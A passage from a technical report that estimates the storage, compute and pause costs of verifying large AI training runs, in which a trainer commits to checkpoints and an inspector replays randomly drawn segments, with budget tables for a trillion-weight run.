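|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights (small GPT-2) | 1.7 GB | 1.7 TB | 17 TB |
| 32 billion (Olmo 3) | 0.45 TB | 450 TB | 4.5 PB |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 2.5 TB | 2.5 PB | 25 PB |
| 1 trillion | 14 TB | 14 PB | 140 PB |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. At an assumed round price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 140 PB costs $2.8 million a month.

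Trainers already save checkpoints fairly often. *BitSnap* describes saving every few hundred steps as typical, to limit the work lost when a machine fails. Machines failed about eight times a day during the training of Llama 3.1. A run of 500,000 steps with a save every 250 would produce 2,000 checkpoints, which would bring the replay share for 299 draws down to 15 per cent. Crash recovery needs only the latest good checkpoint, so trainers can delete the older ones, but they have to keep them for replay.

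Compression reduces storage only moderately. *BitSnap* reports shrinking the model weights 16-fold and the optimizer state twofold, which would reduce 14 bytes per parameter to about six. Part of the saving comes from rounding the stored numbers. A replay that starts from rounded numbers won't reproduce the original result exactly, so the inspector would need a looser tolerance.

Fine-tuning takes much less space when it changes only a small part of the model. In the run that Su and colleagues modelled, saving a checkpoint after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (about 100 terabytes), while saving one every 2,000 steps would take 46.5 gibibytes (about 50 gigabytes). They also used plain gradient descent, which has no running averages to save. With Adam, the trainer would need to store about three times as much.

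### Deleting what was not drawn

Because SciCheck lets the trainer delete undrawn segments after each epoch, the trainer never has to store more than the current epoch and the segments drawn so far. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how much space this saves from the size of real checkpoints:

| Network | Every checkpoint kept | Peak with deletion after each epoch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 2,312 MB | 140 MB | 17 times |
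| Cats and dogs | 292 MB | 60 MB | 5 times |
| Handwritten digits | 697 MB | 74 MB | 9 times |

The saving is smallest for the network with the fewest segments, because ten drawn segments are a large part of an 83-segment run.

A trainer could commit a run of 10,000 segments in 100 stages of 100 segments each. With 299 draws, it would end up keeping about 600 checkpoints for the start and end of each drawn segment, plus 100 for the current stage. For a model with a trillion weights, that is about 10 PB, compared with 140 PB for keeping every checkpoint. If replay is exact, the trainer can keep a hash of each drawn segment's end checkpoint instead of the checkpoint itself, which reduces the remaining storage by almost half.

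Staged deletion saves the trainer money and leaves the inspector's replay work unchanged. But the inspector has to select each segment independently and can't enlarge the sample afterwards. Before each round of deletion, the inspector must also run any other tests that need every checkpoint, such as the memorisation tests that take 1.3 per cent of the training compute.

If the draws are delayed because the inspector or the public beacon is unavailable for a week, the trainer has to store a week's checkpoints or pause the run. The rules should probably require the trainer to keep several stages of checkpoints in reserve, which would take little space compared with keeping all of them.

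### Regenerating checkpoints on request

The trainer can also save storage by hashing the state at every segment boundary during training but keeping only some checkpoints in full, say every tenth. When the inspector draws a segment whose starting checkpoint is missing, the trainer rebuilds it by repeating the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint it kept. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning that rebuilds missing checkpoints this way before trusted hardware checks the drawn segment.

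The regenerated checkpoint must match the hash that the trainer published during the run, and a single rounding difference would change the hash. Regeneration therefore requires exactly repeatable training, at least on the trainer's own machines. If the trainer kept the original files, the replayed results can differ from them within a tolerance.

It also takes a surprising amount of compute. Suppose the trainer keeps every $m$-th checkpoint and the inspector selects each segment with probability $r$. The trainer has to repeat a segment if the inspector drew at least one of the later segments before the next saved checkpoint. If there are $i$ such segments, this happens with probability $1-(1-r)^i$, so the share of the run that the trainer repeats is on average

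$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(1-(1-r)^i\right)$$

With 299 draws from 10,000 segments, $r$ is about 3 per cent, and the inspector replays that share of the run however many checkpoints the trainer keeps. A trainer who keeps one checkpoint in ten has to repeat 12 per cent of the run, and one who keeps one in a hundred has to repeat 68 per cent.

Choi and colleagues suggest that an inspector who doesn't have enough compute to replay a segment could ask the trainer to rerun it and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The inspector would then apply the whole procedure to these shorter segments, and repeat this until the segments are short enough to replay. This shifts most of the work to the trainer, which can be useful when the inspector has few chips. Shavit makes a similar suggestion, partly because a neutral cluster would be much easier to maintain if it didn't have to carry out large-scale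 training.

Without hashes from the original run, however, the trainer could use the request to cheat. Suppose it invented a segment, and the inspector selects that segment and asks for checkpoints that divide it into ten parts. The trainer can then train nine parts honestly and jump to the declared final weights in the tenth. An inspector who replays one part at random has a one in ten chance of finding the jump, while replaying the whole segment would certainly expose it. Checking for unusually large weight changes might still reveal the jump. If the trainer had to publish hashes of the checkpoints for all ten parts during the original run, it could not do the missing training afterwards, because the new checkpoints would not match the hashes.

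### Hashes, pauses, data and chips

Shavit lists three ongoing overheads of his scheme: pauses to save the weights, storage until the inspection, and compute for the replays. The pauses are probably the smallest if the trainer saves efficiently.

*BitSnap* calculates that writing GPT-3's 2.3-terabyte checkpoint to a single fast drive would take about 11 minutes, and a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would take over an hour. But training software divides a checkpoint among the chips, so many drives can write at once. *DataStates-LLM* also points out that the trainer can safely copy the weights while the chips calculate the next gradient, because the weights don't change during that time.

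When Xia and colleagues wrote their checkpoints in the background, the pause for each one fell from about 184 milliseconds to 5.5. Hashing the state after every step added at most 0.74 per cent to the step time, and the commitment and checkpoint writing together added at most 0.20 per cent. They fine-tuned small add-ons to the models, so their checkpoints were far smaller than those of a full training run.

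Hashing a full-sized model quickly requires many processors. At the speed Arun and colleagues measured for Verde, hashing a trillion weights would take half an hour on one processor, or about two seconds if 1,000 processors shared the work. Shavit expects hashing to take little extra compute if it can run on the AI chips.

The trainer also has to keep the training data. Text takes little space. 30 trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 120 terabytes, which is less than nine checkpoints of a trillion-weight model. Video would take far more. A trainer might also want to delete some data early, such as customers' private documents, for legal or commercial reasons, and could then not prove what it had trained on.

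The number of chips the inspector needs could be a bigger obstacle. A trillion-weight checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes, so holding it in memory requires 175 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs additional memory. The inspector also needs the sampled checkpoints, and moving 600 of them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about eight days.

### A budget for one frontier run

The following example combines these costs for a large training run. The prices and the size of the run are assumptions, not figures from any developer:

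- The model has a trillion weights, and the trainer uses 50,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour, which comes to $240 million.
- The run has 500,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 14 minutes. This gives 10,000 segments.
- The inspector makes 299 draws and pays the same as the trainer for each step of training.
- Storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, and the trainer keeps its records for 100 days after the run. Since the records build up gradually during training, this costs as much as storing the full amount for five months.
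- Saving and hashing each checkpoint stops training for three seconds.

| Cost | Keep every checkpoint | Delete undrawn ones daily | Keep one in ten, regenerate the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's replays | $7.2 million | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Storage | $14.0 million | $0.9 million | $1.4 million |
| Trainer's repeated training | – | – | $29.8 million |
| Pauses and hashing | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
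| Total | $22.0 million | $8.9 million | $39.2 million |
| Share of the training budget | 9.2% | 3.7% | 16.3% |

Staged deletion clearly has the lowest overhead. The trainer's overhead is less than 1 per cent of the training budget, and the inspector's is 3 per cent.

Regenerating discarded checkpoints is the most expensive option because storage costs little compared with computing. Keeping one checkpoint for five months costs $1,400, while repeating one segment costs $24,000. Discarding nine in ten checkpoints saves $12.6 million in storage but requires $29.8 million of repeated training. But with fewer than about 120 draws, regeneration would cost less than keeping every checkpoint. A sample of 23 draws, chosen only to deter cheating, would require about $2.5 million of repeated training.

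If the trainer keeps every checkpoint, the cost formula also gives the best number to save. Let $C$ be the price of the run and $c$ the price of storing one checkpoint. Replay and storage together cost

$$\frac{Ck}{N} + cN$$

which is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{Ck}{c}}$$

For this run, the total cost is lowest at about 7,200 checkpoints, with replay and storage costing $10 million each. The 10,000 checkpoints in the example add only about $1 million to the total, so the trainer doesn't have to get the number exactly right. At the best $N$, the total is $2\sqrt{Ckc}$, so ten times as many draws cost only about three times as much.

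Several assumptions could be too favourable. If the inspector's cluster is half as efficient as the trainer's, the replays cost $14.4 million. To finish them in 30 days, the inspector needs about 5,000 chips of the trainer's type, and may have to pay for them all year even if they are idle between inspections. The budget also excludes any slowdown from deterministic training, and a 5 per cent slowdown would cost another $12 million.

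Shavit thought trainers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 20 per cent. He also warned that very strict verification can make countries less likely to comply with an arms control agreement. Where the overhead falls in that range depends mainly on the smallest fabrication the inspector wants to catch. With staged deletion, the example gives:

| Fabricated share to catch with 95% probability | Draws | Segments | Total overhead |
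|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100,000 | 10.4% |

The last row requires a checkpoint every five steps, or about every 86 seconds. Pausing and hashing then take more computing time than the replays, so a trainer would first have to shorten the three-second stop. If a cheater needs only one false step, more checkpoints don't help, because the inspector has to replay 95 per cent of the run however finely the trainer divides it.
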